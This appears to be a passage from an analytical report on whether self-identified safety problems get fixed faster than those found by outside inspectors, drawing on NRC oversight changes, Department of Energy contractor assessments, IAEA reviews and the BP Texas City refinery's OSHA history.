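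| The pump fails a test | Column 2 and a supplemental inspection | Column 2 and a supplemental inspection |

The NRC introduced the new treatment in stages. It rewrote the Action Matrix rules on 14 May 2026, according to its *Change Notice 26-022* (2026), and a revised definition of "licensee-identified" took effect on 18 May. The old definition required "deliberate observation" by plant staff, and the new one also accepts a "good questioning attitude". If an engineer passed the pump on the way to another job and wondered about the stiffness, the problem would now be more likely to count as licensee-identified. A procedure that took effect on 1 July excluded plant-found white findings from supplemental inspections, and the matching instructions for in-depth samples followed on 1 September.

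The commissioners also decided that accumulated white findings would no longer move a plant into Column 3, whoever found the problems. This was more contentious than the credit. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three of the five commissioners disapproved of some part of the package, and two of them supported the credit but opposed this change. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, pointed out that if no plant had collected enough white findings to reach Column 3 since 2015, the rule might be working. Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, thought the decision premature because three white findings might become a better sign that a plant was declining once plant-found problems stopped counting.

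Marzano also expected further changes to affect the count, and they soon did. NRC staff proposed revising routine inspections and the screening of findings in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The commissioners approved the proposal on 25 March, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). To leave less to inspectors' judgement, the revision removed the questions and worked examples they had used to separate minor lapses from findings.

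### Whether credit would speed up repairs

The argument for credit is that it removes a reason not to look for faults. A plant that looks hard will find some, and under the old rules a white fault brought a supplemental inspection no matter how the plant had found it. Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, wrote that the change "incentivizes licensees to proactively identify and promptly resolve issues". The staff made the same claim, as does Riti on behalf of the trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute.

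The claim about looking harder is plausible, but the claim about prompt repairs doesn't follow from it. Under the NRC's definition, credit depends on how the staff noticed the problem and whether they logged it, not on how soon they repaired it. A plant might fix the fault quickly to make a good impression at the follow-up inspection, but it had that reason before 2026 too, when the follow-up was more demanding.

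Riti wants the NRC to go further and credit plants with finding many of the faults that show up during tests, as well as those that their own alarms pick up. He says the labels originally depended on whether a plant's programme was designed to detect the problem, but that from about 2005 the NRC put more weight on how obvious the problem was once it existed. He reviewed white findings since January 2020 and judged that 6 of 28 might change from self-revealed to plant-found under his definition.

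Two parts of Riti's proposal would make the labels less useful for studying repairs. The first is that he would normally credit a plant with problems it finds while preparing for an inspection the NRC has already announced, even though the plant may have looked only because the inspection was coming. If outside audits work partly by pushing organisations to check their own equipment, his label would hide that effect.

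The second concerns problems that a plant has logged but not repaired. Suppose staff log the stiff mechanism in March but don't repair it, and the pump fails in October. Riti would keep the label "licensee-identified", because staff recognised the condition first. He accepts that the failure could affect the problem's rating and the NRC's view of whether the repair was timely. The plant would still get credit for finding a fault that it then failed to fix, which was the problem at Salem.

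The case against giving plants credit for problems they find themselves is that a plant could fix those quickly and still be dangerous because it misses too many others. V.C. Summer went about eight years without the maintenance, and a failed test exposed the lapse. The NRC staff estimated that plants had found only about 20% of the white findings from 2015 to 2024 themselves, though old reports often don't make clear who found the problem. If the estimate is right, failures or inspectors revealed the rest.

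White findings are a skewed sample, since a fault that staff catch early may never become serious enough to be white, so these figures don't show that plants are bad at finding faults in general. The figures aren't especially favourable to routine inspection either. About 65% of the findings above green revealed themselves or emerged when inspectors followed up events, plant reports and known problems. The other 35% came from inspections of security, emergency planning and radiation safety. That leaves none from the routine engineering inspections, in which the NRC looks for hidden weaknesses in equipment.

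The staff listed several objections to their own proposal. Credit could hide a plant's decline if its white findings no longer counted together, and inspectors and plants might waste time arguing over who deserved the credit. A further reward may also be unnecessary, because plants already have a duty to find and log their problems. The staff answered that clear definitions would help and that the old rule on adding up white findings had not moved any plant to Column 3 in ten years. That record gives some reassurance about hidden decline but does not show how fast plants fix problems.

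Neither the staff nor Riti gives any repair times. The critics' best evidence, the long-hidden faults, concerns how long problems go unnoticed. Repair speed comes up in the dispute only when supporters of credit assert that it will improve.

### Why the public data cannot settle it

The NRC's public list of findings, *Quarterly Plant Inspection Findings*, has fields for each finding's significance, who identified it, its item type and the inspection report that describes it, but no field for the date of repair. The NRC also withholds the details of security findings. It has an internal database for planning, scheduling and reporting on inspections, but an inspection date would be a poor substitute for a repair date.

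Researchers could look for correction dates in the inspection reports. For in-depth samples, inspectors have to describe the corrections that the plant has completed or planned, so these reports will include some dates. But a planned correction has no completion date yet, and dates would be scarcest for problems the plant found, because inspectors record those less fully than the ones they find themselves.

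Closure dates would also be a misleading measure of how fast plants fix problems, because they depend partly on when inspectors return, and because white findings that plants identify themselves now go through a different kind of inspection. A supplemental inspection can end while some of the plant's corrections are still only planned, which leaves the team that inspects every three years to check them later.

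The labels would distort the result even if every repair had a date. Suppose plant staff find ten problems. They understand eight and fix each in 30 days, but they misjudge the other two and fix them only after an inspector objects, taking 300 days each. The plant's true average is (8 × 30 + 2 × 300) ÷ 10 = 84 days. Under the NRC's definitions, the two misjudged problems become NRC-identified, so the plant-found average falls to 30 days and two 300-day repairs join the inspectors' group. Staff found all ten problems, but plants would appear in the records to fix their own discoveries ten times as fast as the inspectors'. This bias favours the plant and grows as the plant gets worse at evaluating its problems.

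There are also very few serious findings to compare. Twenty per cent of 84 is about 17, so plants found at most 17 white findings themselves in ten years, against about 67 that they did not. Suppose repair times vary enough that about two-thirds of them lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median. (This corresponds to a standard deviation of 1 in their natural logarithms.) The standard error of the difference between the two groups, in logarithms, is then

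√(1/17 + 1/67) ≈ 0.27.

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 0.53, so the estimated ratio of repair times could be off by a factor of 1.7 in either direction. Plants could be fixing the white findings they identified themselves one and a half times as fast as the rest, and the data might not show it. A fair comparison would also exclude the self-revealed problems from the larger group, which widens the margin further.

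The 2026 change would be hard to use as a natural experiment, even though it altered the consequences mainly for white findings that plants identified themselves. Riti counted 28 white findings in a little over six years, or four to five a year. If plants find a fifth of them, that is only about one a year for the whole country. The NRC also changed its definitions and its screening of findings at around the same time, so an analyst would struggle to separate the effect of credit from the effects of those changes.

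Green findings and the minor problems below them are far more common than more serious findings, and plants log these in their corrective action programmes too. Inspectors already request lists of logged problems before each three-yearly visit. The NRC could compare repair times for problems of similar difficulty if it also asked when each problem was identified, when an interim measure was put in place and when the problem was repaired, and if it recorded who first noticed the problem separately from who first judged it correctly.

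## Energy Department nuclear sites and international reactor reviews: counts of what was fixed

The NRC's public list of findings has no repair dates, but operators usually have them in their own records. Federal assessors have read such records at another group of American nuclear sites, the laboratories, weapons plants and waste sites owned by the US Department of Energy. The department hires private contractors to run these sites and oversees most of their nuclear safety itself. From fiscal year 2019 to 2023, its Office of Enterprise Assessments, which is independent of the managers responsible for the sites, examined how nine contractors dealt with safety problems. The assessment (U.S. Department of Energy, 2024) covers 3,898 problems at places such as Los Alamos, Livermore, Oak Ridge, Hanford and Savannah River.

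For these contractors, the outsider who finds a problem is often the department, through its assessors or the field office that oversees the site. The department is also the contractors' customer and evaluates their performance, so it should have as good a chance as any outsider of getting its findings fixed quickly.

### What the assessors counted

| Measure | Result | Which problems it covers |
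|---|---|---|
| Found by the contractor itself | About 80% or more | Everything the nine contractors logged, 1,000 to 2,100 problems a year each |
| Reported and acted on in time | About 90% | The 3,898 that the assessors reviewed |
| Managed adequately overall | 74% | The same 3,898 |

Six of the nine contractors were late in fixing up to 14% of their problems or left some potentially serious ones unresolved for long periods. At two sites, faults in fire-protection systems went unfixed for more than ten years. The assessment doesn't record who found them.

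Specialists in each field judged whether the contractor had dealt with a problem "in time", given its significance and complexity. The 90% is therefore hard to compare with figures from elsewhere, but unlike a plain count of days, it makes some allowance for hard repairs. If the assessors had split their judgements by who found the problem, they would have produced something close to the comparison that is missing for commercial reactors.

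The gap between 90% and 74% also suggests that a contractor could act promptly and still handle a problem badly, for instance by ranking it too low or leaving its cause alone. One contractor had a near miss in which a falling object could have killed someone. It ranked the event lower than its own procedures required and analysed it less rigorously than the rules called for. In the next three months, while staff were still working on the analysis, two more objects fell and nearly killed people. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Assessment of Issues Management at the Savannah River Site SRNS Facilities* (2020) describes another case, in South Carolina, where an animal on a power pole set off a diesel generator. Staff recorded resetting a breaker as the action that would prevent a recurrence, although this quick fix would not keep animals off the pole.

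### Why the 80% and the 90% cannot be combined

The figures don't show that contractors deal promptly with the problems they find themselves. Contractors found 80% of all the problems they logged, but the 90% dealt with on time is a share of a sample, which at some sites the assessors had tilted towards the more serious problems.

Even if both figures described the same problems, they would leave the answer open. Let *s* be the share of self-found problems that the contractor handled late, and *o* the share of outside-found problems that it handled late. With 80% of problems self-found and 10% late overall,

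0.8*s* + 0.2*o* = 0.10.

The published totals give only one equation for two unknowns, the share of their own discoveries that contractors were late with (*s*) and the share of outsiders' findings that they were late with (*o*). If *s* is 0, *o* is 50%. If *o* is 0, *s* is 12.5%. Contractors could also have been late with 10% of each. The totals are therefore consistent with contractors dealing with outsiders' findings much more slowly than their own, somewhat faster or at the same speed.

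"Self-found" is also used loosely in these records. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of the Management of Safety Issues at the Lawrence Livermore* (2023), the contractor at Livermore in California counted at least 79% of problems as self-found, but most of its entries came from formal assessments and from events. Ordinary workers had found less than 5% in the areas examined. A problem that comes to light through an electric shock or an unexpected discharge of gas is self-revealed, but the contractors use only two categories and apparently count many such problems as self-found.

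The threshold for logging a problem also affects the average time to fix one. The department's assessors also met officials from the NRC, the Navy's reactor programme and NASA, along with people from the commercial nuclear industry. They heard that a typical nuclear power plant with 600 to 1,000 staff logs about 12,000 problems a year, because plants log even pen-and-ink corrections to work instructions, which staff can make in minutes. Lowering the threshold therefore adds many easy self-found problems and shortens the average, even if equipment repairs take as long as before.

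### Where the time went

Much of the delay came before anyone had decided on a repair. Two contractors left problems in draft for up to a year before entering them in the tracking system. Several typically waited a month after an event for a fact-finding report before logging the problems the event had exposed.

At Livermore the contractor's own procedure allowed long waits:

| Step | Time allowed |
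|---|---|
| Log a problem found in an assessment | 30 days after approval of the assessment report |
| Send it for screening | 30 days |
| Screen it and approve its ranking | 30 days |
| Analyse the cause | 60 days |
| Enter the planned corrections | 30 days |

The contractor could meet every deadline in this process and still take 180 days to produce a plan for a problem. The rules for fire-protection assessments were even looser and let staff log problems once a quarter.

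Staff missed even these limits. In February 2019, someone at Livermore noticed that workstations were displaying a set of nuclear criticality controls that their work documents did not allow. These controls prevent an accidental chain reaction. Staff logged the problem in the tracking system 105 days later and closed it in October 2020. Measuring the time to closure from the logging date would leave out those 105 days. In another case, five months after someone logged that an emergency light needed a new battery, the system still showed no planned correction. Someone may have changed the battery without recording it, but the problem's severity or difficulty can hardly explain the delay.

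Root-cause analysis took longer than any other step the assessors timed. Across the nine contractors, a formal root-cause analysis commonly took more than a year to document, and the simpler "apparent cause" version took months. The industry representatives said that commercial plants need 30 to 60 days for the formal analysis and about 30 days for the simpler one, and aim to finish corrections within six months or at the next refuelling shutdown. These figures are the industry's own, but the gap is so large that commercial plants could be considerably slower than they claim and still be much faster than the contractors.

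Five contractors let the person responsible for a problem extend its due date several times with little or no justification and no further approval from management. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Assessment of Mission Support and Test Services, LLC Issues Management* (2020) describes such extensions at the Nevada National Security Site. The inspection requirements for a lightning-protection system were found to be wrong in December 2018, and the contractor extended the due date for correcting them three times without explanation, to January 2021. For less serious problems, the system set a default due date of 90 days and sent a reminder, and many of the people responsible started work only when the reminder arrived.

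The assessors found that the Nevada contractor generally put interim measures in place promptly after incidents. Livermore was less consistent. In September 2020, staff at its laser facility found a gate valve locked open when it should have been locked closed, and they didn't expect to finish the corrections until May 2023. The record describes no interim measure for those 32 months.

Some problems never got a due date because of how staff had classified them. Four contractors filed hundreds of violations and shortcomings as optional improvements, lessons learned or suggestions, and in many cases acted on them late or not at all. These items came from the contractors' own self-assessments, emergency exercises and reviews of how they had responded to emergencies. Counting only formally logged problems would leave out these items, many of them neglected, and make the contractors appear quicker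 to fix problems they found themselves than they were.

### How average ages hid the oldest problems

Five contractors tracked lateness in ways that made very old problems hard to see. Some counted overdue actions, a number that an action's owner can reduce by moving the due date without fixing the problem. Livermore had missed its goal for overdue actions in every quarter since late fiscal year 2019, and it noted in its own analysis that many owners could extend their due dates without formal approval.

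Others used the average age of open problems. Suppose a site has 100 open problems, of which 95 are 60 days old and five are ten years old. The average age is

(95 × 60 + 5 × 3,650) ÷ 100 = 239.5 days.

The Nevada contractor's goal was an average of 250 days, so this hypothetical site would meet the goal even though five of its problems had gone unfixed for a decade.

The average can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the site now fixes 50 of the newer problems and logs no others, the average age of the remaining 50 rises to 419 days, even though the site has done a lot of useful work. Something like this may have happened in Nevada, where the contractor was reducing its number of open problems in 2020 while their average age stayed far above the goal. Between January 2018 and the assessment, that average ranged from 394 to 580 days. About a fifth of the open problems were one to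 two years old, and another fifth were older.

Yet the same contractor typically met its goal of closing 85% of problems within a year. The department doesn't say whether that means 85% of all problems or only of those that had closed. Either way, both figures can be true if most problems closed fairly soon and the rest stayed open for a very long time. Survival analysis, which estimates the share of problems still open after a given number of days, would have shown both groups.

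The department recommended that contractors monitor the age of each problem and that owners explain every year, to senior managers on both sides, why any problem older than two years remains unresolved. It also praised several contractors for tracking slow corrections separately and leaving them out of their usual performance figures. This is sensible if someone senior checks the separate list, but otherwise it is another way for old problems, such as a ten-year-old fire-protection fault, to be overlooked.

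### What the site reports show about source

None of the reports on Livermore, Savannah River and Nevada breaks down its timeliness figures by who found the problem. But each contains some evidence, and Nevada's looks the most useful. In August 2020 the department's Nevada field office complained that the contractor had failed to resolve on time 40% of the trends and concerns the office had raised.

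It would be a mistake to use the 40% as *o* in the equation above, which would give an *s* of 2.5% and make contractors sixteen times as likely to be late with an outsider's finding as with their own. The 40% refers to broad trends and concerns, mostly about how the contractor managed projects, and these take longer to resolve than a missed inspection. It also comes from one site, while the other figures come from nine. The field office was judging the response to its own complaints, and nobody applied the same test to the contractor's own broad concerns. The figure does show that a customer who evaluates the contractor every year can still wait too long for an answer.

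At Livermore, the assessors judged that 43 of the 312 problems they reviewed, or 14%, had not been resolved in time. In their comments on individual problems, they identified nine that the field office had found and described four of those as late. One of the four had waited more than ten months for a plan. These figures can't show how often problems found by the field office were resolved late, because the comments mostly concern badly handled problems and the assessors didn't label the source of every problem.

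The contractor at Livermore was also sometimes slow to deal with problems found by the department's own assessors. In 2021 they reported that a replacement plug fitted to a fire-suppression system in 2016 lacked the required approval from a testing laboratory. The contractor logged seven problems from that visit and missed its 30-day screening limit on all of them. By late 2022 it had postponed the test of the plug to March 2023. The contractor missed the same limit on more than 20 other problems, so it wasn't treating the assessors' findings worse than others, but it clearly wasn't giving them priority.

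Savannah River's rules did favour outside findings. The contractor's procedure put any formal concern from the U.S. Department of Energy in its highest category, which triggered a full root-cause analysis and a later check that the correction had worked. When the department raised a concern about four violations of the site's operating limits, the contractor applied both steps. Violations had averaged 2.5 a quarter in fiscal years 2012 to 2014, and there were none from March 2019 up to the assessment in spring 2020. The department attributes the improvement to the more rigorous treatment.

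This is some evidence that an outsider's complaint can get a better repair, though the decline took years and there was no comparison group. It also suggests that the repair was better because the problem was ranked high enough to require an analysis of its cause. Problems that staff found could get the same analysis, but managers seldom ranked them high enough. From January 2018 to February 2020, managers put no nuclear safety problem in the top category and only 1% in the second, and the assessors found that they ranked problems too low whether staff or outsiders had found them. In 59 of 64 cases where safety equipment could not do its job when needed, managers moved the problem down to a category that required no analysis of the cause. One set of exhaust fans tripped three times in 13 months.

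Even so, Savannah River appeared to fix problems quickly. Only 15 of the problems logged in 2018 at the facilities under review were still open, along with 31 from earlier years. None of the 31 was in the top two categories, but this is less reassuring because the site hardly used those categories.

### When inspectors returned to their own findings

One set of figures in the 2024 assessment covers only problems found by outsiders. It comes from a review, published in March 2022, in which the same federal office went back to eight sites to check whether they had resolved its earlier findings on emergency management. The sites had adequately resolved 29 of the 59 findings, or 49%. Only two of the eight sites had dealt with their findings adequately. For 21 of the other 30 findings, an important reason was that the site had not properly checked whether its correction worked. Some kinds of problem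 had persisted for eight or nine years.

Contractors adequately managed 49% of the outside findings, compared with 74% of all reviewed problems. This gap does not necessarily show that contractors neglect what outsiders find, because emergency management was the weakest of all the fields the assessors examined. At the one contractor whose emergency-management problems they reviewed in the main study, only 42 of 143 (29%) had been managed adequately, a lower share than for the outside findings.

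| Group of problems | Adequate |
|---|---|
| All fields, any source, nine contractors | 74% |
| Emergency management, any source, one contractor | 29% |
| Emergency management, found by federal assessors, eight sites | 49% |

The second comparison isn't sound either. The 29% comes from a single contractor, may include some outside findings, and is based on a test that a contractor could fail through poor paperwork. Still, the reversal shows how much the mix of problems matters.

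The department's inspector general, a separate auditor, found similarly poor results at Savannah River and Los Alamos. For 9 of 18 assessment reports, the corrections had not fully addressed the problems federal assessors had found. Staff at the two sites had not ranked any of these findings as highly significant, although the department defines formal "findings" as deficiencies that deserve a high level of management attention. The contractor decided how much effort to spend on a problem, whatever the assessors had called it in their report.

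Los Alamos also shows how the choice of sample can change an audit's findings. The inspector general reviewed all 40 of the laboratory's high-significance problems from fiscal year 2017 to March 2021 and found records showing that, with few exceptions, the laboratory had identified and corrected the root causes. The Office of Enterprise Assessments reviewed a wider range of problems in 2019 and found that corrections were often years late. Staff rated fewer than 1% of problems as high-significance, so the inspector general had reviewed only the small share that received the most care.

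### International reviews with a fixed return date

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviews nuclear power plants at the invitation of governments. It sends an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART), made up largely of experienced staff from other countries, which compares the plant's practices with the agency's safety standards and records the gaps as recommendations and suggestions. About 18 months later, a smaller team returns and grades each issue as resolved, progressing satisfactorily or progressing insufficiently.

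This arrangement avoids several of the problems above. Outsiders grade every issue, including those the plant hasn't fixed. All the issues have had roughly the same time to be fixed, so the result is the share fixed by a cutoff date.

In a study of repair times, an issue graded as progressing satisfactorily is still open, although satisfactory progress may be all that anyone could reasonably expect on a large modification. Suppose a plant has 20 issues, and the returning team grades 12 as resolved, 7 as progressing satisfactorily and 1 as progressing insufficiently. The plant can announce that 95% of its issues are resolved or on track, but it has fixed 60%.

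The grades also show little about how quickly a plant fixed its problems before the return visit. A plant that fixed its 12 issues in the second month would get the same result as one that fixed them in the seventeenth, because the team knows only that the repairs happened between its visits. The plant knows roughly when the team will return, so repairs may cluster just before the visit, much as software makers seem to time their fixes to the Zero Day Initiative's deadline. A good score might then be due to the scheduled visit rather than to who found the problems.

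Invited reviews also leave out plants whose governments don't ask for one, and the grades don't cover repairs that staff make to prepare for the first visit.

Most importantly, the standard follow-up grades only the issues that the outside team raised, so it has no comparison group. The team could create one with fairly little extra work. On its first visit, it would choose some problems of similar difficulty that staff had logged themselves in the same months, without telling the plant which ones. On its return visit, it would grade both sets.

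## Texas City refinery: internal audits, government citations and overdue repairs

BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, allows a rough comparison of internal and outside findings at one site. Between 2001 and early 2005, BP's own auditors and managers repeatedly listed safety problems that the refinery had not fixed. After an explosion on 23 March 2005, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for safety at work, made its own list with a legal deadline. The two lists include some of the same kind of work.

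The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a distillation tower overfilled it with flammable liquid, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. Relief valves, which open when pressure gets too high, sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel with a tall stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. The dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the drum.

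The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire (15 Killed, 180 Injured)* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Because the CSB was looking for the causes of a disaster, it concentrated on problems that BP had left alone and had less reason to describe those that BP had fixed.

### What BP's own reviews found

Federal process safety rules, which aim to prevent fires, explosions and chemical releases, required the refinery to audit itself every three years. BP staff from other sites did these audits in 2001 and 2004. They had a week for each and mostly examined management systems rather than what workers did. BP also ran several other reviews.

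| Review | What it found about known problems |
|---|---|
| Process safety audit, 2001 | 9% of the recommendations from hazard studies were still open, some of them from 1993; 15% of the open ones were overdue |
| Study for the site director, 2002 | Many equipment inspections were overdue |
| Maintenance assessment, 2003 | Budget limits had stopped most planned actions |
| Health, safety and environment audit, September 2003 | Managers let overdue actions stay overdue |
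| Process safety audit, March 2004 | 20% of open actions were overdue |
| Refinery's own figures, end of 2004 | 79% of process safety actions closed, against a target of 90% |

The 2001 result looks mild. If 9% of recommendations were open and 15% of those were overdue, only about one recommendation in 74 was overdue (0.09 × 0.15 = 0.0135). This doesn't show how late those were, or how many of the 91% that were closed had led to a fix that worked.

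The CSB gives almost no item counts and doesn't divide items by who found the problem, but it does report separately on actions from the refinery's investigations of process safety incidents. At the end of 2004, the refinery had closed only 33% of these actions. They mostly address self-revealed problems, so accidents didn't seem to bring quick repairs. However, the 33% may not be calculated in the same way as the 79%, and some of the actions were only months old because two of the refinery's worst process accidents had happened that year.

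The closure rate for all process safety actions had been 95% in 2002. The manager in charge of process safety thought it had fallen because BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses in 2003. If he was right, paying people to close internal findings could get them closed faster. But bonuses could also encourage people to mark actions as closed without completing them, so some of those counted in the 95% may not have been completed. Leaks and other releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

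BP's managers knew about the backlog. After the September 2003 audit, the site's leader was disappointed because "many things have shown up before". BP's 2005 safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

At the CSB's urging, BP commissioned the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel examined all five of BP's American refineries but did not try to determine the cause of the explosion. Its key findings, reproduced in a blog post by Brazier (2007), include "significant deficiencies" in how BP audited its sites and dealt with process safety actions it had already identified. The CSB reports that the panel found serious process safety problems at all five refineries, which makes it harder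 to blame the overdue work at Texas City on one bad manager there.

### Items closed without a correction

One action item shows how unreliable the closure figures could be. In 1993 a hazard study of the unit that later exploded recommended checking whether its relief valves were big enough. A contractor had already assessed most of the pipes leading from those valves to the blowdown drum, but not the pipe from the tower that operators would overfill in 2005. In March 1994 an engineer read the contractor's results and wrongly concluded that they covered every pipe, so the refinery closed the item.

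In September 2002 a project team considering whether to connect the drum to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour safely, discovered that no complete study existed. The team rejected the flare partly for that reason. Budget cuts had by then pushed the study back to the end of 2004. A new hazard study in 2003 raised the issue again, with a target date of 31 March 2005, eight days after the explosion.

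In the refinery's records, the 1993 item would have taken about a year to close, but the study remained missing for more than 11 years. An average calculated from closure dates would therefore have included one of the refinery's slowest corrections as a fairly quick one.

The refinery's work-order software for routine maintenance also did not require anyone to verify a repair, and maintenance staff told the CSB that they could close unfinished jobs. Managers went ahead with the fatal restart even though they knew that three pieces of equipment on the tower needed repair, including the instrument that measured the liquid level.

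An outside finding had a similar outcome. In 1992 OSHA cited the refinery, then owned by Amoco, because nine relief valves on another unit did not discharge to a safe place. OSHA listed a closed system with a flare as one remedy. Amoco contested the citation, and OSHA withdrew it under a settlement in March 1994, the month of the engineer's mistaken review. Amoco stated that it had analysed the valves under an industry guideline, and that the hazards did not exist or that it had corrected them. The settlement let OSHA visit to check the analysis, but OSHA never did.

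Amoco could cite the guideline in its defence. The CSB later found that the guideline did not address the danger of overfilling a vessel or releasing large amounts of liquid through an open stack. A company can therefore satisfy an outside inspector by meeting a standard that omits the relevant hazard.

Between 1991 and 2002, Amoco's and BP's own engineers also made several proposals to replace the open stacks. None went ahead, mainly because of cost. In early 2002, engineers designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough to serve the unit that later exploded. The refinery's manager told them to leave that unit out to save $150,000.

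OSHA's fines were too small to change that calculation. In the 20 years before the explosion, it cited the refinery for 85 wilful or serious violations and collected $77,860, about half of what BP saved on the flare pipe. Its only planned process safety inspection in that time was in 1998. Its other visits followed events such as accidents and complaints.

### Abatement as a legal duty

When OSHA issues a citation, it sets a date by which the employer must correct each violation, a step it calls *abatement*. According to OSHA's *Citation and Notification of Penalty* (2009), the employer must meet those dates and pay the penalties unless it sends a notice of contest within 15 working days of receiving the citation. The employer can contest the violation, the penalty, the required correction or the date. The dispute then goes to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which is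 independent of OSHA.

If an employer misses the deadline for correcting a violation, OSHA can issue a notification of failure to abate. The penalty at the time was up to $7,000 for each day the violation remained uncorrected. But as OSHA explained when it announced the BP penalties in October 2009, it can issue this notification only after the citation becomes a final order of the commission. Contesting a citation therefore delays the daily penalties that enforce the deadline, while the hazard may remain.

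The delay alone can make contesting a citation worthwhile for a company that expects an expensive repair. Companies also contest citations because they think the inspector is wrong, and sometimes they are right, so enforcing every deadline during a dispute would make some of them pay for unnecessary work.

A problem that a company finds on its own has no comparable deadline. BP's auditors could record that an action was overdue, but they couldn't fine the refinery $7,000 a day for the delay.

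### From the 2005 settlement to the 2009 penalties

After the explosion OSHA found 301 wilful violations, meaning it believed BP had knowingly disregarded the rules or been plainly indifferent to them. BP settled with OSHA on 22 September 2005. It paid about $21 million, then the largest penalty in OSHA's history, and agreed to correct the violations and determine whether individual pieces of equipment had adequate pressure relief. It also agreed to hire an independent auditor and carry out all of the auditor's feasible recommendations.

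| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2005 | BP and OSHA settle |
| June 2006 | The independent auditor recommends, among other things, an industry standard for automatic safety systems |
| May 2009 | OSHA begins a full inspection to check on progress |
| 22 September 2009 | Deadline for the corrections |
| 30 October 2009 | OSHA announces $87.43 million in proposed penalties |
| August 2010 | BP and OSHA settle the failure-to-abate notices |
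| July 2012 | OSHA verifies those corrections and settles most of the other 2009 citations |

The settlement allowed four years, and BP knew from May 2009 that inspectors were on site. OSHA's *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection* nevertheless lists 709 items:

| Problem | Items | Type | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic safety systems not brought up to the standard | 242 | Failure to abate | $50.82 million |
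| Studies of relief devices not done | 28 | Failure to abate | $5.88 million |
| Deficient relief devices | 411 | New, wilful | $28.77 million |
| Operating limits missing from procedures | 28 | New, wilful | $1.96 million |

OSHA charged the maximum of $7,000 a day for 30 days, or $210,000, for each failure to abate. In November 2009 government lawyers discovered that 29 of the 270 notices were duplicates, which left 241 and a total penalty of $50.61 million.

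The problems had lasted much longer than the 30 days. The auditor had recommended the standard for automatic safety systems in June 2006, more than three years earlier. But OSHA counts penalty days from the deadline, so a problem known for three years would draw the same penalty as one known for three weeks.

BP contested everything in the OSHA citations, including the dates (EHS Today, *BP Texas City Refinery Contests OSHA Citations*, 2009). Refinery manager Keith Casey told reporters that the site's process safety work was among the most strenuous the industry had ever seen (Claims Journal, *BP Refinery in Texas Hit with Record $87 Million Fine*, 2009). BP also maintained that it had fully complied with the 2005 agreement (Oil & Gas Journal, *BP, OSHA settle 270 citations at Texas City*).

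The agreement's requirements were open to some argument. One OSHA fact sheet gives 22 September 2009 as the deadline for finishing the corrections, while OSHA's *Timeline of Events* says only that the agreement "expired" that day. OSHA also accepted that BP had made improvements. A company that settles a case it could have won would normally expect a discount, but BP paid the whole $50.61 million.

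The August 2010 settlement gave BP more time. OSHA's *Stipulation and Agreement* (2010) replaced the old corrective actions and dates with new ones, and allowed OSHA to cite BP again if the company missed them. BP set aside $500 million for safety at the refinery, hired independent experts to monitor the work, and sent OSHA quarterly reports. The agreement was to end on 12 March 2012. In July 2012, after inspecting the site, OSHA determined that BP had corrected all the failure-to-abate violations.

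The 439 new citations took until 12 July 2012 to settle, and even then not completely. OSHA's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations* gives the outcomes:

| Outcome | Original citations |
|---|---|
| BP accepted them as wilful or serious | 88 |
| OSHA combined them and reclassified them as repeat violations | 61 |
| OSHA combined them and left them unclassified | 150 |
| OSHA withdrew them | 110 |
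| Still in dispute | 30 |

BP paid $13.03 million of the $30.73 million in penalties that OSHA had proposed, and it had until the end of 2012 to finish the corrections. OSHA withdrew 110 citations because BP produced documents, checked by independent experts, showing that the equipment was not covered by the rules, was out of use or already met the standard.

A quarter of the new citations, 110 in all, were not upheld. A study of repair times should exclude them, because counting them as fixed in July 2012 would add 110 repairs that nobody made, each lasting about 32 months. Internal audits presumably produce mistaken findings too, but staff can quietly drop them.

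### Whether the outside findings got fixed sooner

The work on relief devices is the best comparison because it appears in both sets of records. BP's auditors wrote in 2004 that the refinery had lacked engineering documents for many of its relief valves for about ten years. Under the 2005 settlement, BP had to check the pressure relief on its equipment. By September 2009 it had failed to do so in 28 cases, and OSHA confirmed in July 2012 that BP had corrected them.

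| Work | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief study for the unit that exploded, under BP's own system | 1993 | Still missing at the explosion, March 2005 | More than 11 years |
| Late relief studies, under the settlement | September 2005 | OSHA's check, July 2012 | At most 6 years 10 months |
| Late upgrades to automatic safety systems, under the settlement | June 2006 | OSHA's check, July 2012 | At most 6 years 1 month |

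The work moved faster under the settlement, and the real gap is probably wider than the table shows. The lower two rows cover only the items BP was late with. OSHA doesn't say how many BP finished on time, but the notices concerned only two provisions of the settlement, so BP may well have dealt with most of the specific violations from 2005 by the deadline. The top row is also an extreme case, chosen because the unit blew up.

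But this is weak evidence that outside *discovery* speeds up repairs. BP's staff had known about the missing relief studies for years before OSHA demanded them. Some of the 28 late studies may have covered valves that the 2004 auditors had in mind. Under the definitions used here, those would count as self-found problems that an outsider later forced BP to fix. After 2005, the consequences of leaving such problems unfixed changed, much as they did at Salem when the owner could no longer sell power.

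Money was a large part of that change. BP had told its refineries to cut costs by 25% after the 1999 merger, and in late 2004 it asked for another 25% off the 2005 budget, though the refinery's manager persuaded it to restore a little under half of the cut. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. The 2002 study had recommended spending $235 million more on maintenance. In 2010 BP committed more than twice that amount, though for different work.

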